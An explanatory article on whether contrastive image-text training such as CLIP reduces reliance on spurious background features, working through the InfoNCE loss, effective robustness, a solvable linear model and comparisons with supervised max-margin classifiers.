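# Does contrastive image-text training resist spurious features? The theory and its fit with matched-data experiments

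## Image-text training, spurious features and how robustness is measured

Contrastive image-text training teaches a computer vision model from pictures and their accompanying text, without class labels. It adjusts two neural networks, one for images and one for text, so that an image and its own caption score as similar, while an image and another image's caption score as dissimilar. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP attracted attention partly because its accuracy held up unusually well on test images that differed from the usual benchmark photographs. Researchers have disagreed ever since about the reason, particularly about whether the training method itself makes a model less dependent on misleading cues, such as the grass behind a cow.

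### How the training works

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, its embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. The image encoder embeds every image, the text encoder embeds every caption, and a linear projection gives both kinds of embedding the same number of dimensions. The program then scales each embedding to length one and takes the dot product of every image embedding with every caption embedding, which gives their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. These similarities fill an N-by-N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches in the other N² − N cells (more than a billion for CLIP).

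Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities. It gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i among the N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction does the same for the correct image given caption i. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities, and CLIP learns it along with its other parameters.

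Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and one image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. At τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.77, and the image contributes −log 0.77 = 0.26 to the left-hand sum. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's training allowed, the same similarities give a probability above 0.9999 and almost no loss.

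Each half of this formula is an InfoNCE loss. The name comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which describes the loss as the cross-entropy for picking one true match out of N samples. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) applied a two-way version to medical images and the text that doctors write about them, and CLIP is a simplified and much larger version of that system. Recent work such as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still uses the form with cosine similarity and a temperature. The theorems in this debate instead use a simplified loss that is linear in the similarities.

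The contrastive loss doesn't use class labels. If a batch contains two photographs of cows, the caption of one counts as a wrong answer for the other, just as a caption about a fire engine would, so the model can lower its loss by telling the two cows apart. Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a new classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. They chose this objective for efficiency, not robustness. Their first network, trained to predict the words of each caption, learned slowly. Switching a simpler word-predicting baseline to the contrastive objective made learning about four times as efficient.

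### Classification by prompts

A trained model of this kind can act as a zero-shot classifier, meaning that it can classify a dataset's images without having been trained on that dataset's labels. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cow.", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The model then assigns the image to the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The 400 million web images used in training may well include many cows.

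Prompt wording affects accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the "A photo of a" template added 1.3 points of accuracy over the bare class name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a supervised network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

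A zero-shot CLIP classifier is a linear classifier on the image embedding, with weights from the text encoder. A linear probe leaves the image encoder unchanged but replaces those weights with new ones, fitted to labelled images by logistic regression. For the same CLIP model, the two classifiers therefore differ only in where the last layer comes from.

### Cows, grass and minority examples

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, use the example of training photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. The cow is the core feature, which indicates the class in these photographs and elsewhere. The grass is a spurious feature, since it accompanies the class in training but not in general. Grass is also easier to learn because it is a plain green surface that looks much the same from picture to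 picture, while cows vary in colour, shape and pose.

How misleading the background is depends on how often it agrees with the label. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of cows, typically on grass, and half of camels, typically on sand. The agreement rate p is the share of photographs that show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. If p = 0.95, 950 photographs fit this pattern, and the other 50, which show cows on sand or camels on grass, are the minority examples. If cows and grass are coded as +1 and camels and sand as −1, the correlation between animal and background is r = 2p − 1, which is 0.9 here. At p = 0.5, the correlation is zero and the background gives no information about the animal.

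A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these training photographs right. One that uses only the animal gets 90%, because cows and camels vary so much. If animals stood on either ground equally often, the background classifier's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the animal classifier's would stay at 90%. The background classifier is always wrong on minority examples.

Spurious features affect CLIP too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's model on Waterbirds, a dataset that places water birds and land birds against both water and land. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% of those on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the newer CounterAnimal test set contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal in their usual habitat and in unusual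 ones, such as polar bears on grass.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows CLIP predicting "water ouzel" from the water around the bird. But it also argues that lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself prove that a model relies on the background, and that high accuracy does not prove that it attends to the animal. An animal in an unusual place may also be smaller or half hidden, for example, which could lower accuracy too. Waterbirds provides cleaner evidence because the birds stay the same while the background changes.

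### Effective robustness

Most of the evidence on CLIP comes from a different kind of test, which doesn't isolate a single spurious feature. Researchers measure accuracy on a standard test set, usually ImageNet's, and on a shifted one, such as sketches of the same classes or photographs from another source. Comparing models by shifted accuracy alone can mislead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, where one model drops from 80% on the standard set to 75% on the shifted set and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five.

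Their remedy rests on a regularity that they found when they evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Among models with ordinary ImageNet training, accuracy on the standard test set predicts accuracy on the shifted set closely, and almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above or below that trend:

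$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the trend, which maps a standard accuracy to the expected shifted accuracy. To obtain β, they transform each accuracy a into log(a/(1 − a)), the log odds of a correct answer, and fit a straight line through the standard models only.

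For example, suppose the trend is that the shift multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.57. A model with 75% standard accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 1.71 to 1 after the shift, or 63% accuracy. A model with 85% standard accuracy has odds of 5.67 to 1, which become 3.23 to 1, or 76% accuracy.

| Model (invented) | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Trend predicts | ρ |
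|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 69% | 63% | +6 |
| C | 85% | 76% | 76% | 0 |

Model C has the highest shifted accuracy but no effective robustness, because its standard accuracy accounts for all of its shifted accuracy. Model B lies six points above the line. Model A's drop of 12 points is close to what *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports on ImageNetV2 for most ImageNet models, and Model B's drop of 6 points is close to what it reports for CLIP.

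Before CLIP, real models stayed much closer to the line. Taori and colleagues measured ρ = 0.01 points for a standard ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2. The highest value in their collection was 2.09 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Training on more varied data was the only intervention they found that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. Another ResNet-101, trained on 300 million images, had ρ = −0.23 points.

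A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy falls. If half of model A's answers are replaced with random guesses among 1,000 classes, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% on the original test set and 31.5% on the shifted one. The trend predicts a shifted accuracy of 25.5%, so its effective robustness is now +6, the same as model B's. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, and say that a useful method should improve both. Effective robustness also doesn't identify which features a model relies on. A shifted test set can change backgrounds, drawing style and camera angle together, so effective robustness is at best an indirect measure of how far a model depends on any one spurious feature.

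### The original CLIP result

Radford and colleagues measured CLIP on this scale using seven natural distribution shifts. All their zero-shot models were well above the trend for ImageNet-trained models and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

They then fitted a linear probe to the best model's image embeddings, using the labelled ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly.

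| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |

Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places, and hardly changed on the two remaining sets, both made of video frames. The only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, which was built by closely following the procedure used for ImageNet itself. After the fit, CLIP's effective robustness was about the same as that of the best earlier ImageNet models. Probes trained on only a few labelled images per class kept part of the advantage, which shrank gradually as the number of images grew.

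Part of the zero-shot advantage comes from prompts that can name whatever classes a test set uses. An ImageNet classifier has to map its 1,000 fixed classes onto those of the test set, so it recognises a "person" through classes such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Tailoring the prompts to each test set raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets. The changes given above exclude this effect.

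Radford and colleagues considered whether the labels had taught the probe ImageNet's spurious features, and said they had no confident answer. Their intuition was that a zero-shot model cannot exploit patterns found only in a dataset it has not trained on, but they added that it can still exploit any spurious pattern shared by its training data and the test set. *From What to How* (2025) later gave the idea some support. It compared how well classifiers separate true members of a class from images that merely contain something associated with it, and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers, though considerably worse with ambiguous class names and with text in the image.

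The comparison with ImageNet models also does not show what caused the difference in robustness, because CLIP differed from them in several ways at once: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the contrastive loss and the use of prompts. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

- Xue and colleagues hold that the contrastive objective, given captions that describe the image in detail, makes a model rely less on spurious features than supervised training does.
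- Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, hold that the objective gives no such protection and that models trained with it learn spurious features all the same.
- Fang and colleagues hold that the robustness comes almost entirely from the more diverse training images, with language and the loss function contributing little or nothing.

Xue and colleagues directly dispute the last of these results. They accept that diverse images help, but say they can prove that the training objective and the richness of the captions are also crucial.

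## The linear model that both sides use

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, disagree with Xue and colleagues about how contrastive training affects spurious features, but use almost the same mathematical model. The model represents photographs and captions as vectors of random numbers and the two encoders as matrices, so the outcome of training can be calculated. Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, had already worked out the model's central part, a contrastive loss simple enough to solve exactly.

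### Hidden features, images and captions

Each image-caption pair comes from one hidden feature vector z, a short list of numbers that describes the scene. In the two-feature version, $z_{core}$ measures how much the animal looks like a cow as opposed to a camel, and $z_{spu}$ how much the ground looks like grass as opposed to sand. The label y is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with equal probability, and the background a is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Then

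$$z_{core} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{core}^2), \qquad z_{spu} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{spu}^2), \qquad \Pr(a = y) = p.$$

A typical cow has $z_{core} = 1$, but individual cows vary around that value with standard deviation $\sigma_{core}$, and some look more like camels. Grass varies little, so $\sigma_{spu}$ is small. The agreement rate p is close to 1 in the training data and exactly ½ in the "true distribution" on which both groups test the model. Wang and colleagues also multiply y and a by two constants that set each feature's average strength. Xue and colleagues fix both constants at 1.

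The image and the caption are two noisy views of the same z:

$$x_I = D_I z + \xi_I, \qquad x_T = D_T z + \xi_T.$$

The matrices $D_I$ and $D_T$ differ because pixels and words represent the same feature, such as grass, differently. Each matrix has perpendicular columns of length one, so neither distorts the features. The noise in the image is independent of the noise in the caption, so anything the image and caption share comes from z. This basic version also assumes that the caption states both features in full, including how cow-like the cow is. Real captions rarely do that, and Xue and colleagues relax the assumption in a separate theorem.

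Both encoders are linear. They multiply the image by a matrix $W_I$ and the caption by a matrix $W_T$, and the similarity is the plain dot product of the results:

$$s_{ij} = (W_I x_{I,i})^\top (W_T x_{T,j}) = x_{I,i}^\top M x_{T,j}, \qquad M = W_I^\top W_T.$$

Similarities therefore depend on the encoders only through the product M.

### The loss and its exact solution

For n training pairs, the linearised contrastive loss is

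$$L = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\right]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert_F^2.$$

The bracket compares each wrong match with the right one, first for image i and then for caption i. The last term is a penalty, ρ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M. Without it, the loss could fall without limit, because doubling M doubles every difference.

Solving it takes three steps. The two halves of the bracket run over the same mismatched pairs, so they add up to the same total, and the first part of the loss is just the average similarity of mismatched pairs minus that of matched pairs. Next, each similarity is linear in M: it equals the sum of the entries of M, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of $x_{I,i}x_{T,j}^\top$. Writing ⟨A, B⟩ for that kind of entry-by-entry sum gives

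$$L = -\langle M, S\rangle + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert_F^2, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{I,i}x_{T,i}^\top - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_{I,i}x_{T,j}^\top.$$

S is the cross-covariance matrix of the training pairs, the table of how strongly each image coordinate varies together with each caption coordinate. Completing the square then yields

$$L = \frac{\rho}{2}\left\lVert M - \frac{S}{\rho}\right\rVert_F^2 - \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert S\rVert_F^2.$$

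The second term doesn't depend on the encoders, so the loss is smallest when M = S/ρ. Training therefore amounts to factorising S/ρ into a product of two matrices.

There is one restriction. If the embeddings have k dimensions, M cannot have rank higher than k. When S has a higher rank, the best M keeps the k strongest components of S/ρ and discards the rest, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. This costs little here. Because the two noises are independent, they average out over many pairs, and S approaches $D_I C D_T^\top$, where C is the covariance matrix of the hidden features:

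$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1+\sigma_{core}^2 & r \\ r & 1+\sigma_{spu}^2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad r = 2p-1.$$

C has only two components, so two embedding dimensions are enough to represent it. Xue and colleagues bound the remaining error and show that it vanishes as n grows, provided the noise levels grow no faster than log n.

### Scoring an image against a class prompt

Since $D_I$ and $D_T$ preserve the features, an image with features z and a text with features z′ have a similarity of approximately

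$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_u\sum_v C_{uv}\, z_u z'_v.$$

The model scores an image-text pair by multiplying each image feature by each text feature and adding up the products, weighted by the entries of the covariance matrix. The constant ρ scales all scores equally, so it doesn't change which text scores highest.

To classify, the model needs a text for each class. Xue and colleagues define the class prompt as the average feature vector of the class in the true distribution, passed through $D_T$. For class y that average is (y, 0). The second entry is zero because, in the true distribution, cows stand on grass and sand equally often. The score of an image against the prompt for class y is then

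$$\frac{y}{\rho}\left[(1+\sigma_{core}^2)\,z_{core} + r\,z_{spu}\right].$$

The background still affects the score even though the prompt doesn't mention it, because images of grass usually came with captions about cows and the off-diagonal entry r includes that association in the score.

When p = 0.95, $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, $\sigma_{spu}$ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the matrix has diagonal entries of 2 and 1.01 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9, so the animal gets weight 2 and the background gets weight 0.9.

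| Image | $(z_{core}, z_{spu})$ | Score for "cow" | Score for "camel" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cow on grass | (1, 1) | 2.9 | −2.9 | cow |
| Typical cow on sand | (1, −1) | 1.1 | −1.1 | cow |
| Odd-looking cow on grass | (0.3, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | cow |
| Odd-looking cow on sand | (0.3, −1) | −0.3 | 0.3 | camel |

On sand, a cow needs $z_{core}$ above 0.45 for the model to recognise it.

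The zero in the prompt accounts for part of the zero-shot classifier's advantage. If the prompt were the average cow of the training data, its features would be (1, 0.9), the weights would become 2.81 and 1.81, and the threshold on sand would rise to 0.64. Xue and colleagues defend their definition by noting that CLIP averages over many prompt templates. But templates such as "a good photo of a" vary the wording, and averaging over them may not remove the grass. The definition also gives the zero-shot classifier some information about the true distribution that the supervised classifier in this comparison never receives.

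### What the linear loss keeps and drops of InfoNCE

For image i, the InfoNCE loss of real CLIP training equals

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big).$$

It uses the same differences $s_{ij}-s_{ii}$ as the linear loss. Both losses fall when the right caption outscores the wrong ones. Both also ignore labels, so for an image of a cow, they count the caption of another cow as a wrong answer.

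The linear loss drops the softmax weighting of wrong captions. In the earlier example with similarities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at τ = 0.07, the softmax gives the two wrong captions probabilities of 0.18 and 0.04. InfoNCE pushes them away in that proportion, and hardly pushes at all once both probabilities are near zero. The linear loss pushes both equally hard however well the model already separates them, and only the penalty stops training. CLIP's contrastive loss has no such penalty, but it uses cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1.

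In the two-feature example, the typical cow on sand scores 1.21 against its own full caption, (1, −1), but 2.09 against a caption describing an extremely cow-like cow on grass, (2, 1). The exact minimiser of the linear loss therefore matches the image to the wrong caption in the task that CLIP trains on, because longer vectors get higher scores. This doesn't affect the choice between the two class prompts, which have equal length, but it shows that the linear solution is not simply a small-scale CLIP.

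Nakada and colleagues prove a more limited connection between the two losses. They show that, for linear encoders, each gradient step on any loss in a family that includes both is also a gradient step on −⟨M, S(β)⟩ plus the penalty. S(β) is a cross-covariance matrix in which each pair, matched or mismatched, has its own weight β. For the linear loss the weights are constant, so S(β) stays fixed and the solution above is exact. For InfoNCE the weights come from the current softmax probabilities, so S(β) changes at every step. The result gives the direction of each step but does not determine where training ends.

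They also prove that the linear loss recovers the features that images and captions share, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds even if many pairs are mismatched, as long as a fixed fraction is correct. The shared features include the grass whenever captions mention it, so the theorem does not show that training resists spurious features. Their corresponding guarantee for InfoNCE covers only an approximate procedure, which starts from encoders that are already good, computes the weights once and factorises the resulting matrix. The procedure also gives matched pairs at least 1.1 times their usual weight. Under the standard weighting, the weights of correctly matched pairs shrink towards zero once the encoders are good, which leaves little in the matrix to factorise.

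Xue and colleagues cite this work to argue that the linear loss closely captures the dynamics of CLIP's loss, and they support the claim with experiments. The exact optimum of InfoNCE and training with nonlinear networks need a separate analysis.

### The supervised opponent

For supervised learning, Xue and colleagues rely on a theorem that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). The learner is a linear classifier trained on labelled images by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Its input consists of the core feature, the spurious feature and N noise features. For each image, the squares of the noise features add up to about $\sigma_{noise}^2$. These features correspond to the image noise $\xi_I$ in the model of Xue and colleagues.

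When N is much larger than the number of training images, some linear classifier gets every training image right. Scaling up its weights then always lowers the loss, and the images closest to the decision boundary come to account for most of the remaining loss. Gradient descent therefore approaches the max-margin classifier, the one that separates the classes with the widest gap. Up to scale, it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all classifiers that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

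That preference for small weights determines which feature the classifier uses. With so many noise features, the noise vectors of different images are almost perpendicular, so adding weight along one image's noise raises that image's score and hardly affects any other. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising the image. Raising a score by c this way adds $c^2/\sigma_{noise}^2$ to the sum of squared weights.

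Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, 50 of them minority examples, with $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, $\sigma_{noise}$ = 1 and no variation in the background.

- A classifier that uses only the background, with weight 1, gives the 950 majority photographs a score of 1 straight away. The other 50 score −1 and need a lift of 2 each, at a cost of 4, so the total is about 200.
- A classifier that uses only the animal has to memorise something about roughly two-thirds of all the photographs, because so many animals fall short of a score of 1. Even with the best choice of weight, the total is about 460.
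- The cheapest solution mixes the two, with weight 0.47 on the animal and 0.84 on the background, for a total of about 140.

The max-margin classifier is the mixture. It gives the background 1.8 times the weight of the animal, whereas the contrastive score above gave it less than half. On new photographs, where memorised noise is no help, it gets only about 21% of minority examples right. (The calculation treats the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular and replaces sample totals with their expected values.)

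Sagawa and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. It has five conditions on the data:

- majority examples make up at least 1 − 1/2001 of the training set, or about 99.95%;
- there are at least 100 minority examples;
- $\sigma_{core}^2 \geq 1$;
- $\sigma_{spu}^2 \leq 1/(16\log(100\,n_{maj}))$, where $n_{maj}$ is the number of majority examples;
- $\sigma_{noise}^2 \leq n_{maj}/600^2$.

If N is also large enough, then with high probability the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 2/3 on the worst of the four combinations of label and background. Xue and colleagues restate this as an accuracy of at most 1/3 on minority examples. These examples make up half of the true distribution, so overall accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, even if the classifier gets every other example right.

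The conditions are demanding. The first two together require more than 200,000 training images, and at that size the fourth limits the background's standard deviation to 0.06, compared with at least 1 for the animal. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the example with 1,000 photographs violates three of them and still ends up well below 1/3.

A second part of the theorem shows that the core feature is useful by itself. A classifier trained on unlimited data of this kind, with no noise features and with extra weight on minority examples in the loss, has a worst-group error below 1/4. Once the classifier can fit every training example, reweighting no longer helps, because it doesn't change the max-margin solution. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks trained with reweighting on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated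 with gender. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and the largest ones exceeded 60%. Without reweighting, both small and large networks did badly on the worst group.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regularised linear regression, in which some reliance on a spurious feature can reduce the error on test data that resemble the training data, where the correlation still holds.

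## The case that the objective resists spurious features

Supervised models rely on the grass in the background because cows vary so much. Xue and colleagues argue that in contrastive training, the same variation leads the model to give the animal more weight if every caption describes exactly how its cow looks, because images and captions then vary together more strongly in the animal than in the background. They call this mechanism intra-class contrasting. Their second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, depends on captions that mention things outside the image's own class.

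### Why variation helps

The weights in the zero-shot score are entries of the covariance matrix C, and each entry is the average product of an image feature and a caption feature over the training pairs. When captions are complete, the image and caption have the same animal feature, $z_{core} = y + \zeta_1$, where $\zeta_1$ is the individual animal's deviation from the average of its class. The animal's weight is then

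$$E[z_{core}^2] = E[y^2] + 2E[y\zeta_1] + E[\zeta_1^2] = 1 + \sigma_{core}^2.$$

The background's weight comes from the product of $z_{core}$ and $z_{spu}$. The individual deviations average out, leaving $E[ya]$. Since $ya$ is 1 when the background agrees with the class and −1 when it doesn't, its average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. More variation among cows therefore increases the animal's weight but not the background's, which never exceeds 1.

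For a cow on sand, the score against the cow prompt is, up to a constant,

$$(1+\sigma_{core}^2)(1+\zeta_1) + (2p-1)(-1+\zeta_2),$$

where $\zeta_2$ is the background's own deviation. The model classifies the image correctly when this sum is positive. The sum follows a normal distribution, so the accuracy on minority examples is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2+\sigma_{core}^2-2p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{core}^2)^2\sigma_{core}^2+(2p-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}\right),$$

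where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

When $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, p is close to 1, and the background barely varies, the fraction is 1/2 and accuracy on minority examples is Φ(0.5), or 69%. On the other examples the background helps, and accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%. The true distribution contains both kinds equally often, so overall accuracy is 81%. The best possible classifier would ignore the background and get Φ(1), or 84%. Under the same assumptions, the supervised classifier gets at most a third of minority examples right and at most two-thirds of all examples.

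The contrastive result also holds under weaker conditions than the supervised one. The agreement rate can take any value between ½ and 1, and $\sigma_{core}$ only has to exceed $\sigma_{spu}$ by a fixed amount. The numerator is never negative, so with enough training pairs, accuracy on minority examples doesn't fall below 50%. The number of pairs needed may be large, because the proof's bound on the remaining error shrinks only at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

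The 69% is also the best this mechanism can achieve when p is close to 1, because the formula then reduces to $\Phi(\sigma_{core}/(1+\sigma_{core}^2))$, which is largest at $\sigma_{core}$ = 1. Xue and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows directly from their theorem.

| $\sigma_{core}$ | Weight on animal : background | Accuracy on minority examples | Accuracy using the animal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
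| 0.5 | 1.25 : 1 | 66% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 69% | 84% |
| 2 | 5 : 1 | 66% | 69% |
| 3 | 10 : 1 | 62% | 63% |

When animals vary little, they predict the class very well, but the model gives the background almost as much weight. The model relies mostly on the animal when animals vary a lot, even though they then predict the class less accurately.

To check that the advantage counts as effective robustness, Xue and colleagues compare accuracy on new images from the training distribution. With $\sigma_{core}$ = 1 and no variation in the background, the supervised classifier gives the background at least 1.51 times the weight of the animal and classifies at least 99.4% of these images correctly. The contrastive model's accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93.3% (the paper prints 93.93%). The contrastive model is therefore about six points worse on the training distribution and at least 14 points better on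 the true distribution, so better accuracy in general can't explain its advantage.

### Does contrast within the class do the work?

The name "intra-class contrasting" implies that the model benefits from comparing a picture of one cow with captions about other cows. One way to test this under the linear loss is to change which wrong captions the loss uses and recompute the weights. Xue and colleagues don't do this calculation, but their formulas are enough to do it.

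The linear loss is minimised by the average product over matched pairs minus the average product over mismatched pairs. In a mismatched pair, the image and the caption come from different scenes, so only their class averages matter. In the training data, the average cow has features v = (1, r), with r = 2p − 1, and the average camel has features −v. A mismatched pair contributes $vv^\top$ on average if both scenes are from the same class, and $-vv^\top$ if they are from different classes. With equal numbers of cows and camels, these contributions cancel, leaving only the matched-pair average, C.

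If the loss omits every comparison with a wrong caption from the image's own class, the cancellation fails and the solution becomes

$$C + vv^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 2+\sigma_{core}^2 & 2r \\ 2r & 1+\sigma_{spu}^2+r^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For the cow prompt (1, 0), the core feature has weight $2+\sigma_{core}^2$ and the background has weight 2r, or 3 and 2 in the running example. A cow on sand has an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 3, so accuracy on minority examples falls from 69% to Φ(1/3), about 63%. If the loss uses only wrong captions from the same class, the solution is $C - vv^\top$ and the background's weight is zero.

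| Wrong captions in the linear loss | Weight on animal : background | Accuracy on minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same class only | 1 : 0 | 84% |
| Both classes (the standard loss) | 2 : 1 | 69% |
| None | 2 : 1 | 69% |
| Other class only | 3 : 2 | 63% |

In the standard loss, contrast between classes increases reliance on the background by exactly as much as contrast within the class reduces it. The 2:1 ratio therefore comes from the matched pairs alone, because each image is paired with a caption that describes that particular cow. Training only against wrong captions from the same class would work better, but it requires class labels, which contrastive training doesn't use.

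In the real CLIP loss, InfoNCE, wrong captions about other cows force the encoders to learn how cows differ. If the wrong captions all came from other classes, the loss could reach its minimum even if all cows had the same embedding. With no wrong captions at all, it would be zero whatever the encoders did.

Xue and colleagues tested the real loss by removing same-class pairs from its denominator. They trained CLIP from scratch, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on two collections of captioned photographs. One was COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object. The other was a subset of Conceptual Captions with 296,801 web images in 316 ImageNet classes, and they used 70% of those images for training. They trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data and compared accuracy on held-out images with average accuracy on six test sets: ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.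 At the same accuracy on held-out images, models trained without the same-class pairs had lower average accuracy on the six test sets.

This agrees in direction with the calculated drop from 69% to 63%. But the effect didn't appear when they trained only small three-layer networks on top of CLIP's frozen encoders. They suggest that these networks have too little capacity to respond to the change. CLIP's original training may also have already taught the frozen encoders to tell members of a class apart, which would leave the modified loss little to undo. The six test sets also differ from the training images in many ways, so the experiment supports same-class contrast as a source of robustness in general but doesn't show that it works by reducing reliance on spurious features.

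Their comparison with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) is relevant here too. SupCon pulls together images with the same label and pushes apart images with different labels, so it never contrasts two cows. In a linear version, each image's match is another member of its class rather than its own caption, and the variance term disappears. The animal then has weight 1 and the background has weight r. Xue and colleagues conclude that accuracy on minority examples approaches zero as p approaches 1, and that overall accuracy is at most 50%. This appears to be an error. The relevant term in their proof is

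$$\Phi\left(\frac{2(1-p)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{core}^2+(2p-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}\right),$$

which approaches Φ(0), or 50%. Overall accuracy is then about 74% when $\sigma_{core}$ = 1. SupCon still comes out below contrastive image-text training, but by much less than they state.

Experiments outside image-text training give mixed support. In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) noted that SupCon tends to give all members of a class the same embedding. They added an InfoNCE loss within each class and an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input), which improved worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points over three datasets. Because they added both, the gain doesn't measure the effect of within-class contrast alone. They also argue that spreading out the members of a class isn't enough, since the members could swap places without changing the spread.

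Sobal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *X-Sample Contrastive Loss*, took nearly the opposite approach, training an image encoder with graded targets based on caption similarity, so that two dog photographs count as partial matches rather than mismatches. Their models beat CLIP by 3.3 to 5.6 points on ImageNet-9, a test of recognition with altered backgrounds. They also found that SupCon reached 59.9% with mixed backgrounds, compared with 38.9% for SimCLR, which contrasts every image with every other regardless of class. Xue and colleagues had ranked SupCon's representations below those of methods such as SimCLR. Neither result is conclusive, because SupCon was also 10.9 points more accurate than SimCLR on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the graded loss compares images with images and takes its targets from an already trained text encoder. Still, these results make it hard to argue that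 treating other members of a class as mismatches generally protects a model against misleading backgrounds.

### Features that classes share

The second mechanism, which doesn't depend on how much cows vary, is that captions can mention things that class labels leave out. On their conference poster, Xue and colleagues illustrate this with trees. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, training gives a supervised model no incentive to separate the tree from the colour. But if a photograph labelled "wolf" has bare trees in the background, a caption can mention them, and a model trained on captions can learn from it that trees need not be green.

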